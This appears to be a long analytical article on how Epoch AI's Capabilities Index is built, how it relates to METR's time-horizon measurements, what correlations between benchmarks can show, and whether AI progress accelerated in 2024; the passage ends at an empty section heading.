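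Benchmark scores alone do not determine the index's scale. Adding 10 points to every capability and difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. These two values therefore have no uncertainty, and the interval around any other model's value shows the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

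Epoch now fits the formula with Bayesian statistics, which produce a range of plausible values for each model. It publishes the average of that range as the model's ECI. The method also estimates how noisy each benchmark's results are and gives noisier benchmarks less influence.

METR's own calculation has a similar structure. Nguyen and Fithian point out that it can be viewed as item response theory with human time added. The logarithm of the time horizon replaces capability, and the logarithm of a task's human time replaces difficulty. METR bases difficulty on how long a task takes people, while Epoch infers it from models' scores. But both assume the same S-shaped curve, so the two series shared part of a method even before they shared data.

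### Where the scores come from

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, which Epoch uses to score 264 models. Epoch runs 13 of the benchmarks itself. It takes results for 32 from outside leaderboards and for the remaining 14, mostly older tests such as MMLU and HellaSwag, from developers' own reports. For the tests it runs, Epoch uses Inspect, software from the UK AI Security Institute that METR has also adopted.

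Before fitting the index, Epoch puts every result on a scale from 0 to 1. On a multiple-choice test, it sets the score from random guessing to zero. If a benchmark has a known share of faulty questions, Epoch sets the highest achievable score to one. This matters for the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, because 43% of the problems in its three easier tiers had errors. If a model has several results on one benchmark, for example with different amounts of thinking time, Epoch uses the best. It leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 0.1 and 0.9.

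Developers may publish only their most flattering results. Epoch AI acknowledges this and uses its own tests and independent leaderboards, which report results whether or not they are flattering, to limit the effect of this selective reporting. In the research paper behind the index, which Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* summarises, Epoch's researchers fitted the index once to recent benchmarks that leading developers had reported and once to benchmarks that none of them had reported. Models came out slightly more capable on the first set, by the equivalent of two or three months of progress, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps of that size. Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the index, funded the paper and took part in the research. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as an independent product over which Epoch has full rights.

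The fit uses one overall score per benchmark and no results on individual questions, so all of METR's 228 tasks enter as a single number, just as a small puzzle leaderboard does. The paper acknowledges that, as a result, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding any information.

### The comparison of November 2025

The paper compared the index with METR's chart before METR's results became an input. Its list of 39 benchmarks contains no METR series. The researchers used about 60% of the models that appeared in both series to fit a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, then used the line to predict the horizons of the other 40%. The predictions accounted for most of the variation between those models, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect. When they repeated the exercise with one benchmark at a time in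 place of the index, the median R² was 0.62.

So the index predicted METR's results better than a typical single benchmark did, but the size of the advantage is uncertain because few models appeared in both series. Some single benchmarks predicted the results better than the index did, but each of those had at most 13 models in common with METR, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a reader's notes on the paper of the same name. If the index was tested on ten models, for example, and R² is treated as a squared correlation, an R² of 0.85 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.96.

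The reader's notes give a different R², 0.753, for what appears to be the same test, and Mordi reported 0.92 for a version that Epoch published in December 2025. Both figures fall within the range above, so there is little reason to think the relation tightened between November and December. The two series also rise over time, which alone would produce a fairly high R².

A rule of thumb from the index's launch equates 5 ECI points with one doubling of METR's horizon. That rate came from lining the ECI up with METR's horizons, so when the two series agree after conversion, the match is largely built in and provides little independent confirmation. For example, Epoch AI found that the best models had gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Dividing 14 by 5 gives 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 130 days. METR's own estimate since 2023, on the newer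 task suite, is 131 days.

### When METR's series joined

Epoch's public documents narrow down the date of the change without fixing it:

| Date | Benchmarks in the index | METR's time horizons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launch, autumn 2025 | Nearly 40 | Not included |
| Paper, November 2025 | 39 | Not included |
| Overview, June 2026 | 41 | Unclear, as it gives only a total |
| List of inputs, September 2026 | 59 | Included |

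METR's results seem most likely to have entered the index in the summer of 2026, because it grew by 18 benchmarks between June and September. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that seven recently added benchmarks fed into the index, but it did not name them. An earlier date is possible, since METR's series could have been among the 41 benchmarks in the index in June.

The new input is republished data. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that Epoch takes the horizons directly from METR's analysis, so METR's errors and corrections both pass into the index. Pulse Augur's *METR clarifies AI time horizon metric, highlighting modeling assumptions and limitations* quotes METR on a modelling mistake. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

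A time horizon in minutes doesn't fit naturally into an index built from scores between 0 and 1. Epoch had left out Elo-style ratings, which rank models by their wins against each other, because they are not on that scale. Time horizons have no upper limit either, and Epoch's documentation contains no rule for converting them.

The rule for converting time horizons to scores would matter. Suppose Epoch counted 16 hours, the point above which METR considers its measurements unreliable, as a perfect score. If the score were proportional to the horizon, models with horizons of one hour and four hours would get 6% and 25%. If it were proportional to the logarithm of the horizon, with one minute scoring zero, they would get 60% and 80%. Under the proportional rule, most models from before 2025 would score near zero, where scores give the index little information. Under either rule, all models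 with horizons above 16 hours would score 100%.

METR also influences the index less directly, through MirrorCode, a benchmark it developed with Epoch. MirrorCode is one of the 13 benchmarks that Epoch runs itself, so the results are new and only the tasks come partly from METR.

### How far one input can move the index

This illustration uses a model with 15 benchmark scores, one of them from METR. The results are invented, but the slopes come from WeirdML and ARC-AGI. The illustration treats the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes as known, whereas Epoch estimates them from the same data.

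Each score implies a value for the model's capability, and the ECI is roughly a weighted average of the 15 implied values. It follows from Epoch's formulas that the weight of a benchmark is about proportional to

$$\frac{\alpha_b^2\,\mu(1-\mu)}{\sigma_b^2}$$

where μ is the expected score and σ_b is the benchmark's noise. Steep, precise benchmarks on which the model scores near 50% count most.

Now suppose that METR's horizon for this model is four times as long as the other 14 scores would suggest. That is two doublings, or about 10 ECI points by the launch rule of thumb. If all 15 benchmarks have the same weight, METR's share is one fifteenth and the index rises by 0.7 points. Unequal slopes change the answer a lot, as these three cases with equal noise and equal expected scores show:

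| Slope of METR's series | Slope of the other 14 | METR's share of the weight | Rise in the ECI | Correlation between the errors of the ECI and METR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same as the others | Same as METR's | 7% | 0.7 points | 0.26 |
| 0.21 | 0.08 | 33% | 3.3 points | 0.57 |
| 0.08 | 0.21 | 1% | 0.1 points | 0.10 |

At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, a rise of 0.7 points equals about two and a half weeks of progress, and 3.3 points equals about three months. Epoch's 90% intervals for OpenAI's and Google's leading models of late 2024 and early 2025 are 3 to 5 points wide, so with equal weights METR's contribution is too small to distinguish from noise. It would be noticeable if METR's series were much steeper than the others, or if the model had few other scores. For a model with only four scores, including METR's, an equally weighted METR result would supply a quarter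 of the index and could move it by 2.5 points.

The last column matters more to anyone using one series to check the other. If the benchmarks' errors are independent, the correlation between the error in METR's result and the error in the ECI equals the square root of METR's share, so a share of only 7% produces a correlation of 0.26. This adds to anything the two series already had in common, such as models that developers tuned to do well on tests.

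The overlap also varies by model. METR warns that it may measure a new model late or not at all. If METR has not tested a model, that model's ECI score is calculated without a METR result for it, although METR's results for other models still help set the difficulty of every benchmark.

Since Epoch publishes its code, anyone can measure the effect by removing METR's series, fitting the index again and comparing the scores of the models METR has tested. Removing MirrorCode too would take out METR's other contribution. The November paper reports a cruder test, in which the researchers removed a random selection of benchmarks 100 times and recalculated how fast models were improving. On the scale used then, the median was 0.54 units a year, against 0.55 with every benchmark included, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. Dropping one benchmark out of 59 is therefore unlikely to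 change the overall trend much, though the effect on a single new model could be proportionally larger.

### Predictions made before METR's results

A prediction of METR's result for a new model, made before METR publishes, is better evidence that two measures agree than a line fitted to published results. METR's number can't yet have entered the index, and the forecaster can't adjust the method to match it. Forecasters choose which benchmarks to use, which older models to fit the line to and how much weight to give each one. With fewer than a dozen models to fit, some combination of these choices will nearly always fit well once the results are known.

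Several people have tried to predict METR's horizons from benchmark indices:

| Model | Basis of the prediction | Predicted horizon | METR's result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ECI | 2.6 hours (50%) | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Ten benchmarks, then adjusted by judgment | 8.7 hours (50%) | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's internal version of the ECI | 40.3 hours (50%) | At least 16 hours, for an earlier version |
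| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's internal version of the ECI | 5.5 hours (80%) | 3.1 hours, for an earlier version |

Epoch made the prediction for Opus 4.5 in December 2025. As Mordi reported, Epoch also predicted 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.5 hours for GPT-5.2. The Opus 4.5 prediction was too low by almost one doubling, even though the fit behind it had an R² of 0.92. A fit can have a high R² over the whole history of a series and still be far off for individual models, because most of the variation it explains is the difference between old and new models.

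The forecast for Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026, shortly after the model's release. The forecaster started from Epoch's index and added newer benchmarks, because the latest models had scores on few of the older ones. The forecaster then fitted a line to eight models that METR had already measured, giving more weight to the stronger ones. Opus 4.6 had scores on only four of the benchmarks. An excellent result on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2 was the main reason the estimate was far above 7.9 hours, the average guess of the forecaster's Twitter followers. The forecaster suspected that Anthropic had published its best results and settled on about 8.7 hours.

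METR's estimate of about 12 hours was higher than both the adjusted forecast and the followers' guess. The forecast from benchmark data missed by less than half a doubling, but simply extending METR's own trend does about as well. Opus 4.6 came out about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, and at METR's recent doubling times of 89 to 131 days, a horizon of 4.8 hours would have grown to between 7 and 8.5 hours. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, includes all of these figures, so the result gives little reason to reject any of them.

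The forecast was also sensitive to new data. Later in February, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with many benchmark results, and the forecaster reran the calculation. The new data made ARC-AGI-2 look easier and SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, look harder. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, previously behind Opus 4.6, moved slightly ahead of it, though neither model had any new scores. When a model has only three or four results, its estimated capability depends heavily on the estimated difficulty of each test, so it can move by much more than the 15-score illustration suggests.

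The predictions for Mythos Preview used Anthropic's own version of the ECI. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistician who has worked for both METR and Epoch, compared values read off Anthropic's published chart with METR's horizons. The fit was almost perfect for the 50% horizon, with an R² above 0.99. The predicted 50% horizon for Mythos Preview was 40.3 hours. The longest task in METR's suite takes 30 hours, so the author expected that the suite could not measure a horizon that long and treated the 80% horizon as the one METR could check.

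METR's 80% figure was 3 hours and 6 minutes, a little over half the predicted 5.5 hours. But *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, by the same author, explains that METR had tested a version of Mythos Preview from February or March, while Anthropic's index value was for the version released on 7 April. The UK AI Security Institute had found a substantial gap between the two versions on some of its cyber tests, so a gap in software engineering is plausible too. Until METR tests the released version, it will be unclear whether the error came from the prediction method or from the difference between versions.

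That second post also gives lower predictions for the released version, 33.8 hours at 50% and 4.6 hours at 80%, because Anthropic had recalculated its index from 11 tests instead of 25. The new 80% figure is closer to METR's result, but it does not count as a successful forecast because METR had already published that result.

Anyone testing whether the ECI predicts METR's results in future should save the ECI value from before METR's publication. Once METR publishes a model's horizon and Epoch adds it, the model's ECI moves towards METR's result, and a chart drawn afterwards will show a closer match than the original forecast achieved. The most informative cases would be models released at about the same time for which the ECI predicts clearly different horizons, since extending METR's trend would give them all roughly the same one.

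## What correlations between AI benchmarks can show

Most AI capability benchmarks rank models in much the same order, which makes a close match between the ECI and METR's time horizons less impressive. Several recent studies have measured how strongly these benchmarks agree. It is harder to explain why they agree, and some possible reasons have little to do with whether the measurements are right.

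### Three explanations

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything at once. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities and developers must work on each one, but they improve them all over the same period because customers want them all.

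Shared testing methods are a third possible explanation. If two benchmarks use the same question format, software or AI judge, a model that copes well with that set-up will do well on both, even if they cover different subjects.

The explanations make different predictions once release date is taken into account. A researcher can do this by comparing only models released at about the same time, or by subtracting from each score what a typical model of that date would get. These are the correlations each explanation predicts for what is left:

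| Explanation | Same ability, tested differently | Different abilities, tested differently | Different abilities, tested the same way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One underlying ability | High | High | High |
| Several abilities that grow together | High | Low | Low |
| Shared ways of testing | Low | Low | High |

Real data will be harder to interpret because all three explanations can be partly true. Developers also release large and small models in the same month, and the large ones tend to be better at everything. This keeps correlations high even if the abilities are separate, so a careful test would control for model size as well as release date.

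### How growth alone produces a correlation

Suppose two organisations test the same eight models, released at equal intervals. Each model is 2 points more capable than the one before. Every score is 2 points too high or too low, and the two organisations' errors are unrelated.

| Model | True capability | Series A | Series B | Error in A | Error in B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 102 | 104 | 104 | +2 | +2 |
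| 2 | 104 | 102 | 102 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | 106 | 104 | 108 | −2 | +2 |
| 4 | 108 | 110 | 106 | +2 | −2 |
| 5 | 110 | 108 | 108 | −2 | −2 |
| 6 | 112 | 114 | 114 | +2 | +2 |
| 7 | 114 | 116 | 112 | +2 | −2 |
| 8 | 116 | 114 | 118 | −2 | +2 |

The correlation between the two series is 0.84. Fitting a straight line to each series against release date and keeping only the distances from the line removes the trend. In this example both lines match true capability, so only the errors remain, and their correlation is exactly zero.

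The correlation of 0.84 depends on how much the models improve over the period compared with the size of the errors. The variance of true capability is 21 and the variance of each set of errors is 4, so the correlation is 21 / (21 + 4) = 0.84. With the same rate of growth and size of error, 16 models would give a correlation of about 0.96, and 4 models about 0.56. Following a series for longer therefore raises its correlation with other series without making any measurement more accurate.

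If the errors are partly shared, with a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the series rises only from 0.84 to 0.92, while the correlation after removing the trend rises from 0 to 0.5. The correlation with the trend left in is therefore a poor test of independence, because shared errors barely change it.

Removing the trend gives a better test of whether the two series share errors about individual models. If no correlation remains, there is no sign that they do. A remaining correlation could come from shared errors, but it could also come from real differences in capability between models of the same date, which both series reflect. In the example, if true capability also varied around its trend by as much as the errors do, the remaining correlation would again be 0.5, even with unrelated errors.

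### Epoch's 17 benchmarks

Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between benchmarks in its database. A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median correlation across 17 benchmarks was 0.73, though Epoch gives the number of benchmarks as 15 in its description of the method.

Epoch also sorted the benchmarks by hand into maths, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 between categories, so sharing a subject made little difference. Epoch gives this broad agreement as a reason for combining benchmarks into one index. The ECI had a median correlation of 0.90 with the individual benchmarks, which is to be expected because it is calculated from them.

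Epoch AI did not remove the trend, and it warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates will show higher correlations. Its example is METR's time horizons, which in this dataset run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other tests. Epoch says the effect of release dates helps explain why METR's horizons and FrontierMath correlate so highly with other benchmarks even though current models differ on them.

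Some of the correlations are also imprecise, since Epoch required only five models in common for each pair of benchmarks. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, and 14 of those give a rank correlation of 0.7 or more with any fixed ranking. Two unrelated benchmarks with only five models in common would therefore reach 0.7 about 12% of the time.

### What is left after removing release date

Zhu (2026) did remove the trend in *One Capability or Many?*. The paper used July 2026 data from a leaderboard run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, covering 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations. A configuration is a model at one reasoning setting, so some models appear several times. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

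Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, and the mean rank correlation was 0.79. The first principal component, which is the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variance as possible, accounted for 79.4% of it. These two results are nearly the same finding, because if all pairs of 12 benchmarks had a correlation of 0.79, the first component would account for (1 + 11 × 0.79) / 12, or about 81%, of the variance.

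Zhu writes that correlations this strong are equally consistent with one underlying capability and with several capabilities that improve together. Scores on all the benchmarks rose steeply with release date, and a shared rise produces a large first component even if the abilities have nothing else in common.

To separate the two, Zhu fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date and analysed what remained. Zhu measured how much of the benchmarks' shared variation belongs to the strongest of three factors. Removing the time trends would make that share collapse if the factor were only a time trend, and would leave it unchanged if the factor had nothing to do with time. The share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no drop. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each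 model, the share started at 90.2% and fell by 24.1 points.

So growth over time probably explains some but not all of the agreement. Applying a standard statistical rule to the adjusted scores still gave only one factor, which is evidence for a single ability. But three factors predicted scores on benchmarks of paid and agentic work slightly better than a plain average of the other benchmarks did, explaining 81% of the variation instead of 77%. This was true for linear prediction methods, while the plain average predicted better with methods based on decision trees.

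Zhu's data are of little use for judging the effect of shared testing, because Artificial Analysis runs all 12 benchmarks itself with one set-up, and any quirk of that set-up could raise every correlation. Two of the benchmarks are versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests work in a computer's command line, and two others belong to the τ-Bench family of customer-service tests.

Correlations between benchmarks also partly reflect model size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) used an older leaderboard of open models and subtracted from each model's score the score expected for its size. The mean rank correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Zhu could not do the same because developers no longer publish the size of most leading models.

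### Removing the general factor itself

A more drastic approach is to subtract the general component from every score and look for a pattern in what is left. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) does this for 19 models and five benchmarks. According to the paper, if one ability explained the scores, the remaining correlations between benchmarks should be close to zero, with random signs. Seven of the ten were negative, with a mean of −0.24, and the paper concludes that there are separate groups of abilities.

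The mean leftover correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. When five benchmarks are about equally correlated, the general component is roughly their average, and each model's deviations from that average must sum to zero. This alone gives each pair of benchmarks a correlation of −0.25 once the general component is removed. The differences between pairs are more interesting than the mean, especially the correlation of +0.53 between GSM8K (school maths problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks), although the sample has only 19 models.

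Even a convincing pattern of correlations between benchmarks might not reveal its cause. *AI Cartography* (2026) presents a statistical model in which groups of benchmarks can stay correlated after the general factor is removed, and notes that either shared methods or related content could be the cause.

Epoch found a clearer pattern in the ECI's inputs. The first component captured about half the variance. The second was much smaller and only borderline statistically significant. It separated models that are good at agentic tasks from models that are good at vision and maths. The five models at one end were all Anthropic's, and the five at the other were all OpenAI's. Epoch treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths as a by-product.

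### When the way of testing matters more than the subject

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, by Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), covers the most benchmarks of these studies and is the most sceptical about what benchmarks measure. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety. They dropped eight benchmarks whose rankings were unreliable and grouped the rest by what each is supposed to measure, such as knowledge, reasoning or bias.

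Benchmarks for the same capability should agree with each other more than with benchmarks for different capabilities. Summarization benchmarks did, but without them the mean correlation within capabilities was about the same as the mean correlation between capabilities. The same was true when Desai and colleagues looked separately at models released before October 2024 and models released later. This adjusts for date more crudely than Zhu's method, since models in each group can still have been released many months apart.

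The answers to individual questions showed the same pattern. The researchers used item response theory to test whether giving each model a separate ability score for each benchmark predicted its answers better than giving it a single score. When a knowledge benchmark was paired with a reasoning benchmark, separate scores improved prediction by 0.011 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When two reasoning benchmarks were paired, the improvement was 0.016, so knowledge and reasoning benchmarks were no easier to tell apart than two reasoning benchmarks.

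This is consistent with a single underlying ability, but the choice of models also raises the correlations. The open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and such a wide range of sizes raises correlations between all benchmarks, much as a wide range of release dates does. Epoch used different models and narrower subjects, and did find a modest difference between categories.

Tests of social bias gave the best evidence that a benchmark's method affects its scores. Several of these benchmarks produce separate scores for gender and race bias. If the scores measured what their names suggest, gender scores from two different benchmarks should correlate more strongly than gender and race scores from the same benchmark. Instead, the correlation was higher within the same benchmark, by 0.72 on average.

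Desai and colleagues then looked at whether benchmarks compare a model's answers with a fixed key or ask another AI model to judge them. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, two benchmarks had much more similar rankings if both used an AI judge or neither did. In a regression that included this match and whether the benchmarks shared a subject, the coefficients were 0.53 for matching on the use of an AI judge and −0.06 for sharing a subject.

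If an AI judge gives higher scores to long or confident answers, for example, it will favour the same models on every benchmark it scores, which will make those benchmarks correlate. But the regression is hard to interpret because all the judged benchmarks were safety tests. Comparing judged with unjudged benchmarks is therefore nearly the same as comparing safety with capability benchmarks, and the large coefficient may partly reflect how strongly capability tests correlate with one another.

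The researchers also rescored four benchmarks using Llama-3.3-70B as the judge instead of Qwen3-30B, and the result hardly changed. A quirk of one judge is therefore an unlikely cause, but a bias common to AI judges could still explain the result, and all four benchmarks still shared a judge after the switch. A stronger check would use a different judge for each benchmark.

METR scored the tasks in its version 1.1 suite with programs, so judges do not link that suite to other series. AI judges could still link the ECI to other series through any of its benchmarks that use them.

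### A correlation of 0.93 with the ECI

A high correlation with an established index can look like strong support for a new one. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) built a capability scale to measure how fast AI prices fall for a given level of quality. The scale uses a formula similar to Epoch's, fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores for 782 models. Its rank correlation was 0.930 with the ECI across 504 models and 0.880 with release date across 757.

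Zhu does not find this very reassuring, writing that "almost any competent capability measure would pass these checks". A rough calculation shows why, assuming that the ECI also has a correlation of 0.88 with release date, a figure Zhu does not give. Two scales related only through date would then have a correlation of 0.88 × 0.88, or 0.77. After allowing for date, the remaining correlation would be (0.93 − 0.77) / (1 − 0.77), or about 0.69.

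The remaining 0.69 would not be independent confirmation either, because Zhu took the scores from Epoch's database, which also supplies the data for the ECI. The two scales are largely different calculations from the same results, so they were almost bound to produce similar rankings of the best models.

Rank correlations also leave out the distances between models, so two capability series can rank models almost identically and still show different rates of progress. Zhu removed six benchmarks that showed signs of contamination, meaning that models may have seen the questions in training. The ranking of models barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new rankings. But in one version of the price calculation, the estimated fall in prices slowed from 59% a year to 32%. In the version Zhu had specified in advance, the change was smaller and could have been chance.

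### The test that METR and the ECI still need

To separate the three explanations, researchers would have to fill in the table of predictions with real data. They would need to test several abilities, each in several ways, and use every method on more than one ability. Psychologists have used this design since Campbell and Fiske proposed it in 1959. Researchers would first have to remove the effects of release date and, where known, model size from the scores. Desai and colleagues came closest with the bias benchmarks, and Zhu removed the date trend from a general leaderboard, but neither study combined the two steps.

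Nobody appears to have published such a test for METR's horizons and the ECI. Epoch's November 2025 comparison did not remove the date trend. A fairly easy first step would be to refit the ECI without METR's series, subtract the date trend from both the index and the logarithm of the horizons, and correlate what remains. Neither scale has the trend built in, because Epoch's formula contains no dates and, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, METR uses release dates only to draw its chart.

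The answer would be imprecise because METR's public data cover only 26 models. With that many, a leftover correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% interval from about 0.13 to 0.75. METR also tests mainly leading models, which lie close to the trend, and this leaves little variation to compare. To learn about methods as well, researchers would need the same models' results on software tasks in a different set-up and on unrelated tasks in METR's set-up.

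Epoch also suggests telling the deep and contingent worlds apart by finding an unusual benchmark that no model has trained for and checking whether scores on it follow the general component. This is hard because outsiders do not know what the models have trained on.

None of these tests would show whether the errors in two series' growth rates are independent. If developers tune their models to benchmarks a little more each year, METR's horizons and the ECI will both rise faster than real progress. Subtracting the trend from each series removes this error along with the real progress, so the correlation between what remains could be zero even though both growth rates are too high.

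## Four measures of the 2024 acceleration and the data they share

Epoch AI has reported that the ECI and METR's time horizons both sped up in 2024. Two measures of AI speeding up at the same moment would be more striking than both rising over time, which is expected. According to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best ECI score rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 points a year afterward, an acceleration of about 90%. Epoch calls this consistent with a 40% acceleration in METR's series in October 2024.

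### How well the two breaks match

To find the ECI's break, Epoch took the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 possible dates, fitted two straight lines meeting at each one, and kept the date with the smallest errors, 8 April 2024. Two lines fitted better than one, by odds of 13.5 to 1 on one standard criterion and 5.7 to 1 on a stricter one. But the bend is slight, since the two lines account for 96.5% of the variation and a single line would account for about 94%, based on Epoch's fit statistics. In the paper behind the index, Epoch had described the growth in capabilities as linear.

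The dates do not match closely. Epoch's 90% interval for the ECI's break runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, so METR's October 2024 break falls outside it. METR's date is uncertain too, since only nine models set a new record from October 2024 on in Epoch's copy of the METR data. The two breaks could have the same cause, but the dates alone are poor evidence that they do.

The estimates of the acceleration's size are compatible mainly because the ECI's estimate is so uncertain. Its interval runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier pace, which includes METR's 1.4. The difference between 40% and 90% is large in practice. If time horizons had been doubling every seven months, a 40% acceleration would shorten that to five months and a 90% acceleration to 3.7 months. Over two years, horizons would grow 28-fold in the first case and 91-fold in the second.

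The April date is also hard to reconcile with the usual explanation, the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, only in September 2024. The mismatch may come from Epoch AI's method, which required the two lines to meet at the break and so left no room for a sudden jump. In a follow-up with data from September 2026, Epoch fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. The reasoning line was 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line on the day o1-preview came out, and the two meet in early February 2024 if the reasoning line is extended backwards. A jump in September could therefore look like a gradual acceleration that began months earlier.

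The slope before the break is less certain than the slope after it. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* warns readers about ECI values from before 2023, which Epoch added for this analysis. GPT-3.5, for example, scored 118.6, with an interval from 104 to 122. That interval spans about two years of progress at the earlier pace.

### Eight curves and data not yet seen

The first analysis compared a bent line only with a straight one, so steadily accelerating growth could have produced the same result. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested more possibilities on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine learning tasks.

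Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. Three used straight lines: one line throughout, a line with at most one bend, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The other five curved upwards, ranging from growth that accelerates only logarithmically to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date.

A flexible curve will nearly always fit past data well, so Epoch judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each one to the early part of a series, predicted the later scores, then added one more observation and repeated. Epoch decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the next six months. It also prepared the data in four ways, for instance using only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases of three large developers, and its broad conclusions held in all four.

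On the ECI, METR's horizons and the maths index, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall. Reasoning models jumped once and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several of the upward curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the tests are good evidence of an acceleration but weak evidence about its shape. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best.

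These tests were slightly easier than real forecasts. A forecaster in June 2024, when Epoch's ECI tests begin, would not have known that reasoning models were about to arrive and would need a separate trend line. The early ECI scores also depend partly on later data, because Epoch AI fits the index to all its data at once. This effect is probably small, since adding the older models for the first analysis hardly changed the rankings.

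### What the measures have in common

Three of the four measures accelerated, but Epoch AI built the maths and WeirdML indices largely from benchmarks that the ECI also uses. The ECI column below follows Epoch's September 2026 list, which may differ slightly from the April inputs.

| Data | ECI | METR's horizon | Maths index | WeirdML index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH Level 5 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
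| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| OTIS Mock AIME 2024–2025 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| MathArena | No | No | Yes | No |
| WeirdML V2 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| METR's test results | Probably not in April 2026 | Yes | No | No |

MathArena, a collection of maths contest results, is the only source in the maths index that is not used in the ECI. For the four benchmarks the two measures share, Epoch used results on individual questions for the maths index and overall scores for the ECI. The maths index is therefore more detailed, but a developer that tuned its models to those benchmarks would raise both measures.

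METR's results were probably not yet in the ECI, which grew by only two benchmarks between November 2025 and June 2026. But METR's horizons were probably an input by the September follow-up, so the follow-up's finding that reasoning models gain 14 points a year, against 6 for non-reasoning models, is not fully independent of METR's trend.

By a rough calculation, the overlap makes the three accelerating measures equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Suppose a model has 15 equally weighted scores in the ECI, four of them from the shared maths benchmarks, and the maths index uses only those four. If the benchmarks' errors are unrelated, the errors of the two measures have a correlation of √(4/15), or 0.52. Including MathArena would lower this correlation somewhat. If METR's errors are unrelated to both, the average of the three measures has an error variance of (3 + 2 × 0.52)/9, or 0.45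 (about 1/2.2), times that of a single measure.

That figure covers only the shared results. Epoch also fitted the maths index with the same kind of item response model as the ECI and put both on the same scale, which sets GPT-5 exactly 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those models came out 413 days apart, so both measures must show an average rise of 17.7 points a year between the two releases. A match between their average speeds over that period therefore provides no evidence. However, the scale does not make either measure accelerate, because rescaling a straight line leaves it straight.

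### Why WeirdML could disagree

WeirdML V2 is an input to the ECI, yet it showed no acceleration while the ECI did. Two measures that share data can still disagree, particularly when one supplies only a small part of the other. Epoch AI estimates that WeirdML's slope is less than half of ARC-AGI's. If the two benchmarks had equal noise and similar expected scores, WeirdML would have about a seventh of ARC-AGI's weight in the index, too little for its linear trend to cancel an acceleration in the other benchmarks.

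Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML is different because models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Developers have not focused on training models for these conditions. But the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a real acceleration.

*WeirdML Time Horizons*, by the benchmark's creator, converts the scores to time horizons and reaches a similar result. It puts the doubling time at about five months, from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and notes how well a single curve fits. This calculation uses the same test results as Epoch's, so it adds little to it, but it does show how uncertain the early pace is. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a horizon of 1.9 hours in June 2024, so horizons doubled about every five and a half months before that model and every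 four and a half after it. But the interval for GPT-4 runs from 4 to 51 minutes. If the true value was 51, horizons doubled only about every ten months at first, and the pace then more than doubled.

So WeirdML is weak evidence against a general acceleration. It also has some ties to the other publishers. Its creator says METR supports the benchmark, but WeirdML does not use METR's task results.

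### Lewis's objection

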